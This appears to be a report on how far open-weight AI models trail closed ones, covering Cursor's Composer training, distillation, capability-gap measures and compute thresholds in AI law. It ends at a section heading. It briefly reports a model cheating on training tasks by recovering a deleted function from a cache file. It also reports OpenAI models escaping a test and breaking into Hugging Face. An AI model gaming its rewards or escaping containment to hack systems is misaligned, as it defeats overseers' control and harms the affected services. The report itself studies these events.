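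The extra pretraining seems to have been worthwhile. To test it, Cursor gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of extra pretraining, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The copies with lower loss on code later received higher rewards.

Reinforcement learning at this scale takes considerable skill. DeepSeek's GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cursor found that this could magnify trivial differences, so it removed the step. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem are correct, but half get a reward of 1.00 and half get 0.99 for slightly worse style. After the division, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers had been wrong.

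The model also found ways to cheat. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, on the version released in May, describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, it worked out the deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor used other AI agents to look for such cases. It also gave the model more precise feedback by inserting a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of a mistake. It then trained the model to match, without the hint, the predictions it had made with the hint.

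Composer 2.5 still used Kimi K2.5 as its base, but Cursor says its own training accounted for 85% of the total compute, or 5.7 times what Moonshot had used for K2.5. If K2.5 took as much compute as DeepSeek V3's pretraining, Cursor used about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. This would cost $41 million at 35% utilisation and $144 million at 10%, which is more typical of reinforcement learning. The estimate may be low, because Moonshot made K2.5 by further training an earlier model, K2. Almost no small group could afford this.

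*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, in the newsletter The Batch, compares the result with the leading models of the time.

| Model | Artificial Analysis coding index | Cursor's own benchmark | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest setting | 67 | 64.8% | $4.14 |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 65 | 64.3% | – |
| Composer 2.5 | 63 | 63.2% | $0.44 |

The independent index in the first column is better evidence than Cursor's own benchmark, which resembles the tasks Cursor trained the model on. On the independent index, Composer 2.5 came within four points of the best model, for about a tenth of the cost per task. This near match is limited to one domain. The model accepts only text and works only inside Cursor's products, so the index can't be used to judge its ability elsewhere. Without K2.5's score on the same index, it is also impossible to tell how many of Composer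 2.5's 63 points came from Cursor's training.

### Distillation from closed models

Distillation is cheap, and the large labs object to competitors using it on their models. In an early case, OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing so, which DeepSeek denied. Anthropic has since similarly accused MiniMax. It alleges 13 million exchanges, which Denain and Wu note is more than it attributes to either DeepSeek or Moonshot. Anthropic can count requests in its own records, but it can't tell from the count alone how much of the material was used to train a model.

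A model's behaviour is weaker evidence. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this finding little weight because GLM-5 could have learned this from AI-written web pages. DeepSeek gave the same explanation for the OpenAI answers in V3's training data.

The possible saving is easier to estimate. If each of the 13 million exchanges had a 2,000-token answer, at $25 per million tokens, the answers would cost $650,000, or about 0.5% of what MiniMax spent on development compute in a year. Paying people $10 per answer to write the same number would cost $130 million. The large labs complain that a competitor can get some of the benefit of their research for the price of the tokens.

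The evidence is less clear on how much the answers improve a finished model. The s1 model solved nine more AIME problems after training on 1,000 of Gemini's answers, and Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, let models solve problems their base models could not. But students tend to score close to their teachers. Sky-T1 scored lower than its teacher, QwQ, on AIME (43.3% to 50.0%) and slightly higher on GPQA. The 26 billion tokens in the MiniMax example would be less than 0.1% of MiniMax-M2's pretraining data, so they could not have replaced pretraining. Measuring the benefit would require training the same base model with and without the closed model's answers.

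Open-weight teachers make the dispute less important for small groups. Sky-T1 used one from the start, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the s1 team later replaced Gemini's answers with R1's. If the labs could stop all distillation from closed models, followers would lose only the advantage of the best closed teacher over the best open one. A university group usually has little reason to risk breaking a closed model's terms for that advantage.

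### Whether to build on someone else's model

Starting from an existing model saves a research group millions of dollars and months of work, but the group then depends on the developer's later decisions. It can keep using weights it has already downloaded, subject to their licence, though the developer may not release the next version openly or on the same terms.

A group should settle the licence, and what it will tell customers, before launch, as Cursor's experience shows. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that the launch post for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi, and users began asking which model it was built on. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot then congratulated Cursor and described Cursor's use of the model as part of "an authorized commercial partnership". If Moonshot had objected, Cursor could have faced a legal dispute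 over its main model. A group that needs to know what data its base model was trained on is better off with a fully open model such as Olmo 3, even if that model is weaker.

New releases can also quickly overtake work built on an older model. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, a month after Composer 2, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) confirms that Composer 2.5 still used the older K2.5 in May. Moonshot released K3 in July and K3.1 Pro, made by post-training K3 further, in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a broad index. Moving to a new base can also require more hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi's announcement, nearly three times as many as K2.5.

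A company that spends $1 million on post-training and saves $3.70 per task, the difference in cost between Composer 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, needs to run about 270,000 tasks to recover the money. If a better open-weight model appears after four months, the company has to run about 2,250 tasks a day to break even by then. A $41 million project would require over 90,000 a day. The company should also compare its model with an unmodified open-weight one. DeepSeek V4 Pro was typically cheaper to run than Composer 2.5, so against that model, better results would have to justify the cost of the extra training.

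When a group switches to a new base model, it can reuse its problems, scoring programs and training code, and it can afford to repeat a fine-tuning run that costs $20 or even $450. Repeating a long reinforcement learning run every few months is much harder to justify. Cursor has decided to stop depending on outside base models and is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Few small groups will have that option, so they should put most of their effort into work they can reuse with the next base model.

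## Measuring the gap that remains

The best open-weight model is the best starting point a small group can get for free, and it is usually a few months behind the best closed models. People commonly express this gap as months of delay, points on a capability index, or multiples of compute. These measures can give quite different impressions of the same two models.

### Months of delay

The usual method takes a model's score on a broad index and looks up when a closed model first did as well. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses this rule:

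Delay = the model's release date − the date when a closed model first reached at least the same score

DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1 was the first closed model to reach that score, on December 17, 2024. R1 came out 34 days later, on January 20, 2025.

That figure is generous, because R1 had not matched o1's score of 142.3. The best closed model that R1 beat, o1-mini, was 130 days old. R1's real delay was somewhere between 34 and 130 days. R1's score is also uncertain, with an interval from 135 to 141, and the rule also gives 130 days at the low end.

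The delay also grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Ninety-three days before December 3 is September 1, so K3.1 Pro was one to two months behind when it came out in October.

### Points on a capability index

An open-weight model can be only a few months behind the best closed models and still be much less capable if those models have just improved sharply. In June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

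Points show this difference directly, provided that the index can compare models that took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch AI's index. They assume that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

Score = σ(slope of the test × (capability of the model − difficulty of the test))

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging every model since 2023 on one fixed set of tests, and this method avoids doing so. Each test is too hard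 for earlier models or too easy for later ones.

The size of a point is arbitrary, because Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Converted to this scale, the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data rose about 13 points a year. A single score also doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that uses images.

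### Where models stood in late 2026

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 points, according to Epoch AI. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 13 points a year, the frontier would take about seven months to gain that much, so the four-month figure probably understates the lag in the same way as R1's 34 days.

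In October, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that two other closed models were ahead of them. If the gap that month was average, the best open-weight model would have scored a little over 158.

The delay is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates a gap of six to seven months based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute estimates four to seven months.

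None of these models comes from a small group. Moonshot and Z.ai are well-funded companies, and Amazon is one of the largest buyers of chips. For small groups' own models, we have to estimate an index score from individual tests. Olmo 3.1 Think scored higher than Qwen 3 32B in mathematics and lower in science. A larger Qwen model of the same generation, with 235 billion parameters, scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, and Olmo 3.1 Think is probably no better than that. If so, it trails the October frontier by at least 27 points and about two years, since o1 passed 139 in December 2024.

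Covenant-72B, the largest model trained by pooling chips over the internet, did about as well on MMLU as Llama 2 70B, which scores 114 on the index. GPT-3.5 had passed that level by March 2022. This comparison rests on one test of a base model, so it is very rough.

| Model | Time of comparison | Delay | Index points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models | Average since January 2026 | 4 months | 8 |
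| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 3, 2026 | 93 days | – |
| Amazon Ergo | December 3, 2026 | 177 days | – |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | October 2026 | 6–7 months | – |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | December 2026 | about 2 years or more | at least 27 |
| Covenant-72B | December 2026 | nearly 5 years | about 50 |

A small group that post-trains K3.1 Pro therefore starts about three months behind, while one that does its own pretraining may start two years behind. Marin's new model used more than twice the compute of Olmo 3's main phase and could shorten the two-year gap once it is post-trained.

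All these figures compare released models, and the large labs have better unreleased ones. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, lists scores that Anthropic published on its own version of the index. Anthropic's strongest unreleased model scored 186.3 in November, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the strongest released one. Anthropic's released models had gained 9.5 points in the five months to November, so 6.9 points represents three to four months of progress at that rate. Adding that to the average open-weight delay gives a total lag of seven or eight months, although open-weight developers presumably have unreleased models too.

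### Multiples of compute

The third unit is how many times more compute a follower would need to match the leader using its own methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) shows the calculation with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025, then a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and improved methods in 2026. Its scaling curve for the 2025 methods shows that matching the 2026 model with them would have taken 10^26 FLOP.

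A follower that still has the 2025 methods and 10^25 FLOP is therefore behind by a factor of 10. A factor of 3 comes from the leader's larger run and a factor of 3.3 from its better methods. The follower can match the larger run by spending more money, but it has to discover or copy the better methods.

Most scaling curves predict pretraining loss, which leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but 机器之心 gives their scores on Anthropic's index as 130, 132.9 and 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A compute multiple based on loss, such as Magic's factor of 50, compares base models and can be badly wrong for finished ones.

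### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without any single training run above that level.

Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, and the strongest ones may have used more compute. In a reply to backslashN, the commentator Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models did, and probably Opus 5.5, giving 3 × 10^26 FLOP as an example for Fable 5. If the guess is right, the disclosure applies mainly to models a step below Anthropic's best.

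Even so, the price of a single run no longer explains much of the gap. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million at $2 per GPU-hour, or 1.6% of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. The earlier estimate of nearly $500 million, for a run with heavy reinforcement learning at late-2026 GPU rental prices, is only 5% of that bill. Either sum is too much for a university, but a start-up like Mirendil, which raised $1 billion in November, could pay both.

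### What the rest of the money buys

Much of the rest goes to research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the two inputs to research are labour, whether human or AI, and compute for experiments:

Rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI agents gave a small group as much research labour as Anthropic has. Anthropic spent at least $4.5 billion on development compute in the first half of 2026. If the group spent $30 million in the same period, it would have 1/150 as much compute and, by this formula, progress about a tenth as fast. The exponents are guesses, but under any formula in which experiments matter, the large lab has a lead that agents alone can't remove. Tadepalli also argues that AI explains less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration once growth in research compute is taken into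 account, whereas METR estimates that it explains about 80%.

The formula does not account for what a small group can learn from others, and some important ideas were cheap to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists examples, including FlashAttention, a faster way to compare the tokens in a text with one another, and reports that it took 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP to develop. At 35% utilisation that is about 500 H100-hours, or $1,400 at the late-2026 rental price. A university group can make a discovery of this kind, but making dozens and testing how they work together is much harder.

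The large labs also have to serve their users, which takes a great deal of compute for a popular model. Processing a token for a user takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so serving 44 trillion tokens with DeepSeek V3 takes as much as its entire pretraining. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for paying customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day across all its models, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Providers do less arithmetic than these token counts imply because they can reuse work on text they have already processed.

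A small group can avoid this expense by publishing its weights and letting companies like Fireworks run the model, but those companies then collect most of the revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, which it can spend on the next round of research.

### Cheaper for followers, further for leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of better algorithms in their work on compute efficiency and the spread of AI capabilities. A given capability becomes cheaper for everyone to achieve, so more groups can reach it. The largest spender can also use the same improvement to build a more capable model than it could before.

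Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a group with 10^25 FLOP could do next year what takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP today. A lab with 10^26 FLOP would improve by the same factor, so it would still be ahead by a factor of 10.

If the follower gets every improvement as soon as the leader does, we can convert this factor into a delay:

Delay in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth in efficiency)

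| Leader's compute advantage | Efficiency grows 6-fold a year | 4-fold a year | 2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 15 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 100 times | 31 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 1,000 times | 46 months | 60 months | 120 months |

The think tank CNAS forecast that the cost of training a model of a given ability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or 4-fold a year, partly because chips would get cheaper. Estimates of the yearly rate vary partly because they start from different models. DeepSeek V3 took about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. Extending that pace to a full year gives a reduction of more than 200-fold, but only because Llama used unusually much arithmetic for a model of its ability.

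Recent Chinese models have done better than the table suggests. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, which implies a delay of at least 15 months if compute grows sixfold a year. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is only six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. One likely reason is that the final training runs differ in size much less than the companies' budgets do. A threefold difference would give a delay of about seven months. Distillation from closed models may also help explain the shorter delay.

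### Whether followers catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues that models trained on small budgets will eventually come close to the best ones, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. The scaling law from earlier, L = A·C^(−α) + E, shows how this could happen.

Suppose α is 0.1, the leader has 100 times the follower's compute, and the follower's loss is 0.50 above the floor E. The leader's loss is then 0.32 above the floor, a gap of 0.18. Suppose efficiency then grows sixfold a year for both, while the leader triples its compute every year and the follower adds none. After five years, the follower's loss is 0.20 above the floor and the leader's is 0.07. The gap has shrunk to 0.13, even though the leader's compute advantage has grown from 100-fold to more than 24,000-fold.

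The arithmetic is sound, but a small gap in loss can be a large gap in ability. Anthropic's strongest unreleased model has a loss of 0.225, only 0.012 lower than Fable 5.2's 0.237. Yet it scores 6.9 points higher on the index, nearly as large a gap as the one between open-weight models and the closed frontier, though better post-training may explain some of that. The argument works best for tasks with a ceiling. Once a cheap model can summarise a document as well as anyone needs, a better model adds little. In cybersecurity or research, where people compete, a slight advantage can still be worth a lot.

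#### Gains that depend on scale

The example also assumes that a better method helps the follower as much as the leader, but work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that some improvements save a larger share of compute in larger runs. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25 FLOP.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains available to very small training runs. They combined public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Over the whole period, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The product is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year, far below Ho and colleagues' sixfold.

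Scale probably doesn't explain all of this difference, since Patel and Han left out post-training and everything the labs kept secret. The problem is also much worse for a hobbyist than for a start-up. A start-up's run of 10^25 FLOP would be a million times larger than Patel and Han's and only ten times smaller than a run of 10^26, so it should get most of the benefit of methods that work at the frontier.

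#### Gains that stay secret

If a lab keeps a year's worth of improvements to itself, and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, a follower needs six times as much compute to match it or has to wait another year. Labs have good reason to keep their methods secret. IT之家 reports that McCandlish attributed much of Claude's recent progress to better algorithms and acknowledged that disclosing even the total compute had a competitive downside.

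Cotra and Denain found that the annual fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss grew sevenfold, from 0.022 to 0.156. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as four to ten times, and reports that improvement on capability indices did not speed up as much. If new methods caused the faster fall and OpenAI keeps them secret, followers' base models are falling further behind.

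But the change may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and used compute that had become available in the meantime. On this view, much of the steep fall is OpenAI catching up to where it would otherwise have been.

Anthropic's figures offer some support for gw's view that part of OpenAI's jump was a one-time gain. The loss of Anthropic's released models fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Counting its strongest unreleased model, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 between April and November 2026, or about 0.043 a year. That is 2.4 times as fast, a much smaller acceleration than OpenAI's. The comparison is loose because the two companies measure loss on different text.

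So far, the gap between open-weight and closed models shows little sign of closing. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at three months and 7 points, and since January 2026 it has been four months and 8 points. That change is too small to show that open-weight developers are falling further behind. But they have had to spend more each year to keep up, so a group with a fixed budget should expect to do worse than they have.

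## Setting a compute threshold in law

Laws in Europe and the United States use training compute to determine which AI models and developers have extra safety duties. For example, a developer that trains a model with more than a set number of FLOP may have to test it for dangerous abilities or report serious incidents. Lawmakers set these thresholds when only a few rich companies could reach them. Training has since become cheaper, and a small group can now afford to cross the lower threshold. It has also become more efficient, so some of the strongest models stay below the higher one.

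### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before the model exists, from the planned number of parameters and tokens. This lets a regulator prepare before training ends, whereas abilities can't be tested until there is a model. Heim and Koessler (2024) add in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is cheap to calculate and that outsiders, such as the cloud company renting out the chips, can check it without learning trade secrets. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods usually gets a weaker model.

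A compute threshold also used to cover only the richest developers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the combined training compute of 2023's notable models at 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, so at most 13 of them could have used 10^25 FLOP or more. A threshold at that level exempted universities and nearly all start-ups.

Heim and Koessler recommend a compute threshold as a first filter to decide whose models regulators hear about and which developers must investigate their models' risks. The results of those investigations should then determine most of the precautions. Heim and Koessler do not claim that compute measures danger, since some large models pose little risk and some small ones could pose a lot.

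A compute threshold can acceptably catch some harmless models, since this only leads to unnecessary testing. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because its developer may then have no duty to tell anyone about it. Heim and Koessler therefore expect regulators to adjust the threshold over time, but they give reasons to move it in either direction. Regulators might lower it because better algorithms let developers build capable models with less compute, or raise it because cheaper training brings more small developers above it. Both of these developments have now happened, so no single threshold can solve both problems.

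### The rules in force

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as those above it.

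The Act's explanatory text, in Recital 111, counts compute from all "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. It names pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Counting this extra compute can put a group over the threshold. Suppose a team generates 10 trillion tokens with a model that has 35 billion active parameters, keeps the best tenth, and then does a training run that takes 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the text takes 7 × 10^23 FLOP. If the discarded text counts, the total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the 10^25 threshold.

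Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pretraining in 2024, arguing that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to a model's compute, and about 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. That argument is weaker now, because later training can add far more. Cursor's own training, for example, made up 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute, so a regulator who counted only Moonshot's original pretraining would miss most of it.

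They also pointed out that there was no standard way to measure training compute. The two counts of DeepSeek V3's pretraining given earlier, for example, differ by about 13%. This matters only to developers close to the threshold, who would be wise to assume the higher count.

#### California

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. According to the National Law Review, it defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer under the law.

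The most demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, including a less detailed transparency report. Lawmakers added the revenue test late, through an amendment that a July 2025 California State Assembly analysis says set it at $100 million to avoid overburdening small start-ups. They later raised the figure.

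California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that nothing guarantees the thresholds will keep pace with training methods. The legislature foresaw part of this problem and included a finding in the bill that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may need further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

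#### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, combined the 10^26 threshold with a cost test. It covered models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, and models distilled from them using more than $5 million of compute. Amendments agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act brought it closer to California's law, partly by adopting the $500 million revenue test. The act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois has since passed its own law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

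The federal government has twice adopted and then withdrawn a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers of models above the threshold to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. The order also set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which a university could cross for about $160,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, placed requirements on models above 10^26, and the Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

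Proposals in Congress have kept the same threshold. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to submit them to a federal testing programme. Meanwhile, Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws.

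| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Other test for the main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None, but the Commission can add models below the line | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Enacted |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | None | Proposed |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | None | Revoked January 2025 |
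| AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | None | Rescinded May 2025 |

### Testing the lines from both ends

A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million at $2 per H100-hour, or $22 million at late-2026 prices, so a well-funded start-up can cross the European threshold. The price could fall further with 8-bit arithmetic, which costs less than 16-bit arithmetic but counts the same under the wording of both laws. The run would cost $4 million on gaming cards like the Puro-2B team's, if a group could train so large a model on them.

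None of the fully open models described earlier has crossed the threshold, but a project that used twice as much computing time as Apertus would have the same duties as Google if it offered its model in the EU.

Post-training can also put a company over a compute threshold. Cursor's own training for Composer 2.5 used an estimated 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the duties of its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Cursor used 5.7 times the original compute. A university group that fine-tunes an open-weight model on a few GPUs uses far less than a third.

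DeepSeek V3 and R1 together took about a third of 10^25 FLOP to train, so the EU's presumption would not have applied to either, even though R1 matched o1's reasoning ability. Magic's figures imply that DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining took around 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also below the EU threshold, though that excludes post-training. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP.

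The 10^25 threshold therefore still catches most models from the large American labs, but it misses some strong Chinese models, and small groups can reach it. The 10^26 threshold does not affect small groups, but it also misses models that have advanced the frontier. SB 53 only partly makes up for this. Once a company has trained one model above the threshold, it remains a frontier developer, but the reports it must publish concern its frontier models, and models below the threshold do not count as frontier models, however capable they are.

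### How many models each line will catch

A regulator choosing a threshold needs to know how many models it will cover. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. They forecast a median of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148).

They reached these numbers by first assuming that the compute used for all AI work grows 4.1-fold a year, and that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, falling to 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then split the training compute between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, and counted the models above each threshold.

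Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then assumes that other models' sizes will be distributed below it as they have been in the past. The median forecast is about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. By the start of 2030, the median is over 200. Growth at a steady rate between those dates would give about 120 at the start of 2029, which is within Kumar and Manning's range.

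Both forecasts differ from the number of models a regulator would oversee. Kumar and Manning include models that developers release only in China, which European and American rules would not cover, and leave out companies that take on duties by modifying someone else's model. Epoch AI counts V3 and R1 as one model because they share a pretraining run, while a law might count them separately.

#### If training needs less compute

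Both forecasts depend on how much compute developers put into each model, which cheaper training does not necessarily reduce. A lab with a better method can use less compute to build the same model, or the same compute to build a better one. The forecasts fail if labs stop making their final runs bigger, and there are signs of this. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, but no public estimate in 2026 exceeded the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4, from 2025.

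The forecast of 30 models above 10^26 FLOP therefore looks too high. Most of the year's Claude models are below that threshold, and several may share one pretraining run, in which case Epoch AI would count them as one model. The conservative figure of 10 is probably closer, although outsiders can't check this because most labs keep their training compute secret.

The 2028 forecasts are less sensitive than they might seem to the share of compute that goes to released models. If that share were 10% instead of 40%, every run in Kumar and Manning's model would be about a quarter of the size. Total compute grows about fourfold a year, so this would delay the growth in their counts by about a year. The counts of models above 10^25 should be the most reliable, since more companies can afford such a run each year and even an efficient large lab often exceeds that level.

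Even a correct count of the models above 10^26 FLOP would not make that a good threshold. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, training a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. In 2028, regulators could be occupied with 81 models above the threshold while equally dangerous models fall below it.

### Anthropic's proposal to lower the line

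When Sam McCandlish disclosed the figure for the Claude models in December 2026, he also used it to argue for changing the law. According to IT之家, he said that compute tracks progress at the frontier less well than people expected, because much of the recent improvement came from algorithms. As AI does more of the work on algorithms, models could improve faster without larger training runs. A threshold of 10^26 may therefore miss capable models, and regulators should also consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research.

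Anthropic supported SB 53 and called the law's compute threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. If Anthropic's training is as efficient as the company believes, more of its models fall between the current and proposed thresholds.

If lawmakers kept the $500 million revenue test, the proposal would cover the models that SB 53 misses without adding to universities' duties. But this would not last, because a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 15 months of progress if efficiency grows sixfold a year, or about 20 months if it grows fourfold. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass. If the legislature passed the proposal in 2027, by January 2028 a model equal to one that takes 10^26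 FLOP to train today would take about 1.4 × 10^25, barely above the new threshold.

The case for a narrow law is that experts do not yet agree on what counts as dangerous behaviour in a model. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53's reports can provide the information for better rules later, though it too says the definition of a frontier model could be improved. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) likewise describes the law as a way to gather evidence. This argument works only if the threshold is in the right place, because the state gets no reports on models the law does not cover.

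#### Whether the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the law

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models. McCandlish cited the incident as an example of what falls outside the rules when they rely only on the 10^26 compute threshold.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The compute threshold may not have been the reason, because the law also has a harm threshold. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes amendments that limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Under the final text, a developer that loses control of a frontier model has to report it as a loss-of-control incident only if someone dies or is injured. The law defines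 a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

No one has reported harm of that kind from the break-in, so the law would probably not have covered it even if every model involved had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI has not published the models' training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the threshold would also have excluded them. The example supports McCandlish's broader point that the law has gaps, but it is weak evidence for lowering the threshold. To learn about such incidents, a state has to change what developers must report.

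In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had earlier opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November, a state review recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of development, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies. The announcement mentions no minimum size, and without one, a start-up with a single server would have to meet the same baseline as Anthropic.

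### What the alternatives would mean for a university group

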